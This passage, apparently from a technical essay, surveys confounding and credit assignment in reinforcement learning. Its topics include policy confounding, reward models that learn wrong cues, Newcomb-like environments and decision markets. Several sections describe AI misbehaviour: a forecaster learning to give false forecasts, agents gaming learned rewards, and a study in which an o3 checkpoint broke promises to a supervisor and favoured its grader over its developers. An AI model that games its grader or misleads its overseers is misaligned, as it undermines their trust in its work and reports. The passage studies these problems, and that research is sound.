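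A forecaster could again learn to lie if a developer trains it by reinforcement learning and scores it only on the action that the agent then takes. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another 5% of the time. Under the quadratic rule that Chen and colleagues use, an honest forecaster scores 0.5 on average, because the agent takes the better action and its result is hard to predict. A forecaster that says the better action has no chance of success scores 0.905, because the agent then takes the other action, which almost always fails and so is easier to predict. Reinforcement learning would favour the false forecast if the forecaster ever tried it. This is again an inference, but *Joint Scoring Rules* raises the same concern about AI predictors that forecast each possible action.

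Unlike governments and companies, trainers can also repeat the same decision as often as they like. They can start the same coding task eight times, make the agent ask a question in four of the runs, compare the outcomes, and discard the code. A bad choice wastes some computing time. Most of the objections to making a company's decisions at random therefore don't apply in a test environment, but they do apply when the agent works for real users.

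The trainer can often also remove the cause of the problem by showing the value model everything the acting agent saw and training it on runs in which the agent tried each action. Errors in a model used only as a baseline cancel out, so errors do harm only when predictions differ between actions and someone uses those predictions to choose or reward actions.

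## Policies and reward models that learn the wrong cue

When an agent trains on its own runs, each action gets the right credit on average in the situations the agent meets. But if several features of a situation always occur together, credit cannot determine which of them the network learns to respond to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Running right did lead to the reward in every training level, so the credit was correct, and the habit fails only when the coin is moved.

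Here the right cue, the input feature the policy should respond to, is the coin's position, and the right-hand end of the level is a wrong cue. A reward model, a network trained to score runs, can also learn wrong cues, and any agent that trains on its scores will then pursue them.

### A hint that is usually right

In an arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a policy learned to rely on a wrong cue. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint, but only correct answers earned a reward. They varied how often the hint was right during training, from 10% to 90%, and trained three models at each level. They then tested every model on 512 questions whose hints were all wrong.

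When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no influence by the end of training. At 50%, one of the three models ended up following nearly every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two of the three did. A random guess among the four options is right 25% of the time, so models learned to follow wrong hints only when the training hints were more accurate than guessing.

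Training didn't correct the habit later, even though arithmetic would have earned more than the best hints, since models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions. This is probably because the models that relied on the hint found it before they had learned the arithmetic. The trainer compares eight answers to the same question, and once all eight follow the hint, they earn the same reward and get zero credit. The other models presumably learned to calculate first.

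### A habit that the policy creates

The researchers in that experiment put the wrong cue into the data, but a policy can also create one by itself. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding, where cues correlate with rewards only because the policy keeps to its usual paths.

The main example is a maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal, and then has to walk to the right, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the matching goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so it seems to need to remember the colour until it reaches a goal.

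A trained agent doesn't need to remember the signal. If the signal is green, the agent immediately moves up and follows the upper path, and if it is purple, the agent moves down and follows the lower one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so a rule such as "on the upper path, go to the green goal" always earns the full reward.

Suau and colleagues explain this with a causal graph. The signal and the final location together determine the reward. If the agent moves at random, nothing connects the signal to the location. The trained policy connects them, because the signal determines the first move, which determines every later location. In their graph, the policy is a common cause of what the agent observes now and what it observes later. We can also describe the signal as the common cause of location and reward, with the policy supplying the link to location.

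The difference between seeing and imposing then applies to the location. Leaving out the cost of steps:

- Whenever the trained agent arrives at the green goal, the reward is +1.
- If someone puts the agent at the green goal, the reward is +1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one. If both signals are equally common, the average is 0.

To test this, the researchers trained agents in the ordinary maze and then put ice in the middle. The ice pushed agents on the upper path down to the lower one, and vice versa. An agent that remembered the signal could still reach the right goal, but one that relied only on its location would always head for the wrong one. With PPO, which trains on the current policy's own runs, agents at first improved on both the icy and ordinary mazes, but their performance on the icy maze fell once they had settled on their usual paths.

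The same thing happened in two other mazes. In one, the agent always starts beside a key that it needs for a door at the far end, and it learned that being near the door means having the key. When the researchers started it near the door, it failed. In the other, every observation includes the agent's row, so the agent needs no memory. But the usual path never leaves the top row, so the agent learned to ignore the row and got lost when a diversion forced it into the bottom row.

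For a coding agent, the number of turns could have the same role as the location. Suppose the agent always installs the software a project needs in its first few turns. The software is then always there by turn 10, so the agent has no reason to track whether it installed it. If a user hands the agent a half-finished session at turn 10 in which the software is missing, the agent may run the tests anyway and mistake the errors for bugs in the code.

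### Why this differs from a hidden cause

In the maze, the error is in how the network would act in places the policy no longer visits. The credit for each action is correct wherever the policy does go, and the agent was missing no information, since it saw the signal and could have remembered it. In the running example, by contrast, the new agent could not see task difficulty in the recorded runs, so asking a question got the wrong credit.

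Fresh runs from the current policy are usually recommended because they protect against hidden causes, but they are the worst data for policy confounding, since they all follow the same paths. DQN, which trained on a store of 100,000 experiences from many earlier policies, did well in both the ordinary and altered versions of all three mazes. When the researchers cut the store to 10,000 in the Frozen T-Maze, it soon contained only recent runs, and DQN's performance on the icy maze also declined.

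The other remedies also widen the range of paths. Making DQN choose 10% of its actions at random protected it even with the small store. When the researchers replaced 20% of PPO's actions with random ones, its performance on the icy maze no longer declined. In the maze with the key, random actions weren't always enough, presumably because they seldom bring an agent to the door without the key. Starting some training runs near the door would create that situation directly.

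Random actions lower reward during training, and too many of them change which policy is best. For example, a path along a cliff edge is no longer worth taking if the agent often moves at random. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete solution, and they tested only small grid mazes. They cite earlier reports, though, of agents in larger simulations that relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions. It is not known how often language-model agents form such habits, but GRPO in its usual form trains on runs from the current policy, which is the kind of data that encourages them.

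### Reward models with the right answers

Developers often have no test that can score a run, so they ask people which of two runs they prefer and train a reward model to predict the answers. The usual formula gives each run a total score r and assumes that:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. The developer then trains an agent to earn a high score.

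In the first systematic study of what can go wrong, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used in place of human judges to say which run was better. They produced runs of varying quality by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy. With the largest set of 52,326 comparisons, the results were:

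| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of agent trained on the learned reward | Success of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents did learn to score well on the reward they were trained on. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward gave this behavior 45.0 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the agent trained on the true reward. The true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

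The reward model gave a little credit for how fast the arm's joints turned, which the true reward does not include. In the feeding task, it learned to score how far forward the spoon was instead of its distance from the mouth. The spoon never went behind the patient's head in the recorded runs, so the two measures agreed in the data. An agent that optimized forward position pushed the spoon into the patient's head and beyond.

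A language model that judges coding runs could be wrong in the same way. Suppose that care causes agents to repair more bugs and to write slightly longer explanations. The judge learns to give 1 point for a correct repair and 0.01 points for each line of explanation. If every recorded explanation has between 10 and 20 lines, correct runs score 1.10 to 1.20 and wrong ones 0.10 to 0.20, so the judge ranks every correct run above every wrong one. An agent trained on these scores can then earn 2 points by writing 200 lines and repairing nothing.

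This is why a reward model's accuracy on new pairs is a poor guide to how well an agent trained on it will behave. The new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, where the wrong cue varies little and rarely changes the ranking, but the agent can change that cue as much as the environment allows. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad agents. The lookup table that stood in for a C compiler exploited a flaw in a fixed measure, whereas the flaw in these reward models comes from an association in their training data.

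Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. Removing the irrelevant inputs worked much better in the reaching task, where performance improved almost steadily with each one removed. This requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, though in the invented example a developer could hide the explanation from the judge.

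Tien and colleagues also suggest collecting preferences repeatedly. The developer trains an agent on the learned reward, asks people to compare its runs, and adds their answers to the data. People would mark down the spinning robot or the 200-line explanation. These answers add the comparisons the original data lacked, but only if people can recognise what is wrong with the new runs.

### Means treated as ends

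A reward model can also misjudge a feature that does help bring about the result, unlike the features in the preceding errors. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

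The standard formula for preferences assumes that people compare two short stretches of behavior only by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider where each stretch leads, so that they compare:

rewards so far + value of the final state

The value of a state is the reward that a person expects to follow from it, relative to the long-run average. If the choices are between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Training an agent on this learned reward therefore rewards it for being in promising states. If the choices are between longer sequences of steps, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

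Even a little of this can be disastrous, as a problem with three states shows. In the waiting state, the agent earns nothing and has a 1% chance at each step of reaching the means. There it loses 1 point per step and can either stay or go on to the goal, which earns 100 points and sends it back to waiting. If the agent always goes straight from the means to the goal, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

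Suppose the reward model gives the means +5 instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 points, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 point of true reward per step, which is the worst possible result in this problem. With these numbers, a learned reward made of 98% true reward and 2% value would be barely safe, but at 3% value the agent would stay at the means.

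Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a problem sensitive to this error. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and the agent must be able to occupy a low-reward, high-value state as often as it likes. A coding agent might meet both conditions if a judge rewarded it for every new test it wrote, because good tests usually come before a good repair. The agent could keep earning rewards by writing tests, but finishing the repair would end them. The researchers prove their result only for the three-state problem, and acknowledge that their exact definition of the mixture probably won't hold in real settings.

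This error comes from rewarding the agent for a state's value each time it is there. It can't be explained by confounding, since being at the means does cause later success. A developer who wants to reward progress should instead reward the change in value from one state to the next, as Juliani and colleagues did with their bonuses. The agent would then earn no bonus for staying at the means and would still lose 1 point per step. The same applies to a value model that a developer uses to reward individual steps.

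### What varied training can separate

If two cues always agree, an obvious remedy is to add situations in which they don't. The evidence so far supports this for particular cues. Hints that were no more accurate than guessing had no lasting influence, and random actions kept the maze agents from relying on their location.

But one cue, what the grader will reward, agrees with the reward in every possible training situation. A grader is whatever process scores a run, such as a set of tests or a judge. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. An agent that does this with accurate beliefs will earn a high reward in any environment, however varied the training.

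Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can be very rare at first and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough.

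A rough calculation shows why. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the push that a behavior gets from one batch of GRPO training is proportional to:

share of runs that contain it × its average credit

The push toward asking in the running example has the same form.

A behavior that is rare at the start is reinforced only slightly at first, and the time it takes to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which starts in 1% of runs, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts in 0.01%. If both earn the same extra reward, the trick becomes common about 100 times sooner in a single environment. After that, the general strategy earns little more than the policy already does.

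When the same total number of runs is spread across many environments, each trick is reinforced only in its own environment, while the general strategy is reinforced in all of them. The general strategy overtakes the tricks once there are more than 100 environments. If it had started ten times rarer, it would have needed ten times as many. This boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot, and *Physics of RL* reports the same shape.

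The calculation assumes that the general strategy is a single disposition, which the network strengthens everywhere at once, and that no trick carries over between environments. It also applies to any other general strategy, including doing what the user wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that do very well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. An agent that follows the grader earns more than one that follows the developer's intentions only in environments where the grader departs from those intentions. The calculation is therefore a better reason to check the graders of new environments than to avoid variety.

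Some evidence suggests that developers can forecast such changes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers 318 training runs and concludes that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicts its later course better than frequency alone. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a small model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. Neither result depends on whether the behavior or feature causes the reward, so these forecasts can flag a cue that is likely to strengthen but can't show whether it is the wrong one.

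### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about the grader. Stating the new belief in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented articles and other documents that presented the grader's preferences as fact (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

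They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f, such as a certain way of writing loops, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure, which Højmark and colleagues call the grader gap, is:

rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the developer prefers it

Both copies read about both options, so any increase in a feature due only to familiarity would occur in both and cancel out when they are compared. A positive gap means the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes than to the developer's. A gap of zero could mean that the model gives them equal weight or ignores both.

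The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. It broke its promise at these rates:

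| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it read any of the documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

Because the researchers imposed the beliefs, the gap at each stage is a causal effect, which most studies of wrong cues cannot establish. They also checked the method on models with known tendencies. In a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version. A second model trained to cheat changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly it had learned to cheat.

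The researchers observed the gap growing during training in only one run of one model. They did not vary the diversity of the training environments, so the result fits van der Weij and colleagues' prediction without testing it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

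Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than to measure. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, which could work for something as visible as following a wrong hint. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing reward-seeking may only teach the model that this grader penalizes a certain behavior. The model would then avoid that behavior in order to earn reward, which is the motive the penalty was meant to remove.

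## When the environment predicts the agent's choice

In the running example, the minus 26 is a misleading correlation, and nobody would defend acting on it. The agent should act on the effect of asking. But philosophers have argued for over half a century about a problem in which someone predicts the agent's choice and arranges the outcome to match, and many of them think the agent should act on the correlation in that case.

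### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time.

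In evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what usually happens when the agent takes it, given by P(Y | A). One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory uses P(Y | do(A)) instead. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the box, so if the box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

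People disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. The slides *newcomb paradox again* report an online poll of 31,854 votes in which 53.5% chose one box. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% preferred two boxes, 21.3% preferred one, and the rest gave another answer.

To a causal theorist, the agent's disposition is a confounder because it causes both the choice and the prediction, so the $799,000 difference is as spurious as the minus 26. *Egan and Agents* quotes a case with the same structure from the philosopher Huw Price. A bodily state that precedes migraines makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a headache. The chocolate itself does no harm, so giving it up to avoid migraines would be silly. David Lewis accused evidential theory of recommending this kind of behavior, which he called managing the news.

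Evidential theorists can answer that someone who notices the craving already has the bad news, so eating the chocolate adds nothing to it. This is another case of Schulte and Poupart's lemma, since the craving drives the choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also doubt Lewis's charge. They point out that anyone working out what they would get from an action wants to consider only the worlds in which they take it.

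Oesterheld and Conitzer note that one argument against causal decision theorists is that they tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, thinks causal theorists have a good reply, that people can do well because of their opportunities rather than their decisions. Two-boxers mostly faced an empty box, and they took everything that was there. Wells then constructs a different problem in which, he argues, evidential theorists end up poorer and cannot give the same reply.

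### Repeating what worked

Evidential choice needs less data than causal choice, which requires data from interventions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that for evidential choice, it's enough to watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, did and got.

An agent that learns from outcome rewards can collect the first kind of data by itself. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that follows the "law of effect", meaning that it repeats actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Suppose the agent faces many independent rounds of Newcomb's problem, tries both actions often, and records the average reward for each. As the rounds accumulate, each average approaches E[R | a], the expected reward given the action. Evidential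 decision theory chooses the action with the highest E[R | a], so an agent that picks the action with the highest average comes to choose the same way. Here the averages approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the agent learns to one-box.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) describes an early test of unmodified learning algorithms on a version of Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned the actions with the highest expected utility. The paper left methods based on causal decision theory for later work.

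The problem is more complicated when the agent randomises, a case Oesterheld discusses in *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (2018). Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability 0.8, and the predictor knows this probability but cannot foresee the random draw. The predictor fills the box 80% of the time, independently of what the agent then does. The agent therefore receives $800,000 on average when it one-boxes and $801,000 when it two-boxes. Two-boxing looks better if the agent compares actions, but if it compares policies, meaning different probabilities of one-boxing, higher probabilities still earn more.

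### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues study this second kind of predictor in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They consider it more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while others may know its probabilities from its source code. In their "Newcomblike decision processes", rewards and the next state can depend on the policy itself as well as on the action.

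In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 when full and the transparent box holds 5. Let p be the probability of one-boxing, which is also the probability that the opaque box is full.

| p | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing beats one-boxing by 5 in every row. But the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, where p is its probability of one-boxing, so the best policy is to always one-box.

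Bell and colleagues analyse value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action and use these estimates to choose what to do. They prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If it settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimate for that action would eventually be lower than its estimate for a better one, and the learner would abandon the policy. In the table, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5 instead of 10.

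The learner has to keep exploring to get accurate estimates for every action. If it stops, a weaker condition applies, and only the actions it still takes have to be equally good. Always one-boxing meets this condition, because a learner that never two-boxes never finds out about the extra 5.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best policy, and there can be several ratifiable policies that earn different rewards. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself, and each gets 2 if both choose option a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable and earns 2. Always choosing b is also ratifiable but earns 1, and choosing a with probability 1/3 is ratifiable but earns only 2/3 on average.

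### What each learner compares

The two results are compatible. Bell and colleagues explain that Oesterheld's learner assigns values to whatever the agent chooses, such as a whole policy, while their own learner chooses policies but assigns values to actions.

The distinction resembles the one between pooled and adjusted comparisons. Suppose a log contains 100 rounds played with p = 0.1 and 100 with p = 0.9. Over the whole log, one-boxing earned an average of 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8, but within each policy, one-boxing earned an average of 5 less than two-boxing. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, with the policy as the confounder. Here, adjusting for the confounder leads the learner to the worse policy. The learner should instead compare the policies' overall averages, which are 5.5 for p = 0.1 and 9.5 for p = 0.9.

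Schulte and Poupart's lemma still holds here. When the policy is fixed, the difference of 5 is the causal effect of drawing one action instead of the other. But training changes the policy, and comparing actions under a fixed policy cannot measure the effect of that change.

The usual policy-gradient estimate has the same problem. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but their example is simple enough to check. The usual derivation drops the terms for the environment because it assumes they don't depend on the network's weights, but here they do. Suppose the network has one logit for one-boxing, which it chooses with probability p. The usual estimate of the gradient is −5p(1 − p), but the true gradient of the average reward is +5p(1 − p), so the update has the right size and the wrong sign. If the predictor foresaw each individual draw, the rewards would be 10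 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and the usual estimate would be correct.

Much of the philosophical dispute between causal and evidential decision theory disappears for a developer who trains the policy before anyone predicts it. The policy then causally influences the prediction, so both theories recommend training an agent that one-boxes. According to *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019), philosophers have pointed out that both theories would also advise an agent to modify itself to follow a slightly different theory.

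### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Their simplest example is an old puzzle called Death in Damascus. The agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city he predicts it will choose. The agent gets 10 if it chooses the other city and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

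An ε-greedy learner, a common type, takes the action that looks best, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it explores at random. It can't randomize evenly between the two cities, so it can't converge. When it favours Damascus, Death goes there, and Aleppo starts to look better. The learner switches, and Death follows. With ε at 1%, it earns about 0.2 per round. Over many rounds it might spend equal time in both cities, so its log would look like that of the best policy, even though its choice in any given round is almost entirely predictable.

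Learners that choose in proportion to how good each action looks, and become more decisive only slowly, can do better. In a version of the puzzle with unequal payoffs, they reliably found the best policy (choosing Aleppo two thirds of the time) if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which these learners almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the three actions, and whenever a learner gets close to that policy, the rewards push the learner away.

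They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities, if the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win, but they couldn't prove it. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners kept cycling between the moves, and the cycles grew longer.

### Drivers, viewers and users

Bell and colleagues' main real-world example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company has each car choose randomly every day between a careful and an aggressive style, without other drivers knowing which. The cars probably have fewer accidents on careful days, enough to justify the slower trips. If the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off, as people have reportedly done to real self-driving cars. Trips take even longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The randomised experiment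 correctly measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, but the company needed to know the effect of a careful policy, which includes how other drivers respond to it.

Recommendation systems are another example. Someone who would enjoy a cat video may skip it because they know watching it will fill their recommendations with cats. A recommendation's success therefore depends partly on what people believe about the system's policy.

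A coding agent could have the same problem with its users. Suppose that asking a question raises success on any given request by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. Users who learn that the agent always asks may stop writing clear requests. If this lowers success by 15 points, an agent that always asks succeeds 45% of the time, which is worse than never asking. GRPO would not detect this, because it only compares runs that start from the same request, and asking always helps among those runs.

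Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to what the car does, not to its policy. A fixed set of training tasks doesn't respond to the policy at all, so the problem is more likely to appear after the agent is released. Oesterheld also thinks the two decision theories probably differ little in most situations, though he expects AI to expose the differences more often because software is easy to copy.

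One possible fix is to estimate the reward of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues mention networks that predict expected reward from the policy, which would avoid the problem in principle, but they don't know how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes another approach, an agent that accounts for the environment's dependence on its policy and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward, given its uncertainty. So far it handles only single-state problems with a finite number of outcomes.

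### Whose decision theory does a reward teach?

Often a person or another model, the overseer, scores the agent's actions. Oesterheld calls an agent that tries to maximise such a score "approval-directed". If the overseer scores an action by how much good it expects the action to do, the agent and the overseer each rely on a decision theory, the agent to maximise its score and the overseer to calculate it. Which of the two theories determines the agent's behavior depends on what the overseer sees.

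Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem, and its overseer sees how much money the agent received before giving the score. Knowing which boxes the agent took then adds nothing to the overseer's estimate of the payoff, so the score is the same whether the overseer uses causal or evidential decision theory. Whether the agent one-boxes therefore depends on how the agent itself makes decisions.

If the overseer sees only the action, it has to estimate how much money the agent got. An evidential overseer would give 900,000 points for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. A causal overseer who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty would give 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's own decision theory no longer matters, because the score depends only on the action and even a causal agent can see which action scores higher.

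Oesterheld notes that a causal overseer who wants to teach an agent to two-box has to give scores she knows are inaccurate. The overseer agrees that an agent that has just two-boxed has probably earned about $1,000, but if she bases the score on that estimate, she will teach the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake.

An outcome reward corresponds to the overseer who sees the money, and a value model that scores actions before the result is known corresponds to the one who doesn't. If the value model learned P(Y | A) from recorded runs, its scores are evidential. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. That isn't true of a value model that isn't given the task difficulty, but the same reasoning applies. Even an agent that understood that questions help would stop asking them if its reward were the model's score, which is 42% for asking and 68% for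 not asking.

Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should make sure the overseer gives its scores before observing any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the action and the result, developers have to make sure the agent and the overseer use the same theory. His proofs cover a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, so they don't show which theory an agent will learn during training.

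### Is futarchy evidential?

In a decision market, the payout rule plays the overseer's role. The organiser refunds bets on the option not taken, so prices settle at P(Y | A). *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* therefore concludes that decision markets implement a form of evidential decision theory. It credits Oesterheld with noticing this in 2017, using Newcomb's problem as his example, and adds that it holds even if the traders follow causal decision theory. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* concludes that someone who follows causal decision theory can't use such prices to decide.

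A commenter on Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* asked whether a futarchy would take one box in Newcomb's problem. It would if the predictor anticipates the market's decision with 90% accuracy, because traders should then value the payoff at $900,000 if the market picks one box and $101,000 if it picks two.

Dynomight describes the flaw in futarchy statistically, as the difference between seeing and doing, without calling futarchy evidential. The post compares conditional prices to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels die less often, partly because they are richer and thinner. It lists Oesterheld's article among earlier discussions of the "same (similar?) point".

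Futarchy chooses as an evidential decision maker would in Newcomb's problem and in Huitfeldt's election, but not always in Dynomight's coin example. In the variant where the market closes at a random time, it may close before any news arrives, and the organiser then flips the overpriced trick coin instead of the one that lands heads 60% of the time. An evidential decision maker at that moment would know that no news had come, put the trick coin's chance of heads at 59%, and choose the other coin. A causal decision maker would do the same.

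## Testing a credit rule before relying on it

The credit a rule assigns to an action may reflect the action's effect, a hidden common cause or luck, and the credit alone doesn't show which. To find out, a developer can test the rule on cases where the right answer is known, and then on the real agent. It makes sense to run checks that need only arithmetic before experiments on live users.

### Suppose the action does nothing

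Huitfeldt's election example applies a general test that he describes in a comment under *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In this test, you assume that the action has no effect and work out what the estimate would be. If the estimate isn't always zero, the estimator is biased.

In the running example, suppose that questions make no difference, so runs succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones either way. The agent still asks mostly on hard tasks. Runs with a question then succeed on 160 of 200 easy tasks and 160 of 800 hard ones, or 32% overall, while runs without one succeed 68% of the time. The pooled comparison charges a harmless action 36 points. Here is how several rules do on the same test:

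| Credit rule | Question with no effect | Question worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled success rates | −36 points | −26 points |
| Success rates adjusted for difficulty | 0 | +10 points |
| Policy gradient with correct propensities | 0 | +0.016 per task |
| Policy gradient that assumes a 50% propensity | −0.09 per task | −0.065 per task |
| Policy gradient with a baseline that uses the user's reply | 0 | 0 |

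The last rule passes the null test only because it never gives asking any credit, so a rule also has to find an effect where there is one. The arithmetic takes only minutes, but the test depends on the developer thinking of the right confounder. A developer who assumed that all tasks were equally hard would get zero from the pooled comparison too, and would miss the confounding by task difficulty.

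A developer can run the same test on a whole training system by assigning rewards at random. No action can then affect the reward, so training shouldn't favour any of them on average. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this with GRPO on the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's score on the MATH-500 maths problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The share of answers in which it reasoned by writing code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%.

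Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. With a cap of 1.2 times the old probability, an action at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so actions that are already common can gain the most. Other researchers found that the Qwen models had probably seen the test problems before, and suspect that training merely brought out memorised solutions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews these conflicting findings. Under either explanation, a higher benchmark score after training is poor evidence that the credit was right. The test requires a full training run, and preferably runs on more than one kind of model, since random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

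### Negative controls

Working out the null case by hand requires a guess about what drives the agent's choices. Epidemiologists use real data instead, repeating the analysis with an action that cannot affect the outcome, or with an outcome that the action cannot affect. Any association they find must come from something other than a causal effect. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), such a control must have no causal link to the action or outcome under study, and it must share the same sources of bias.

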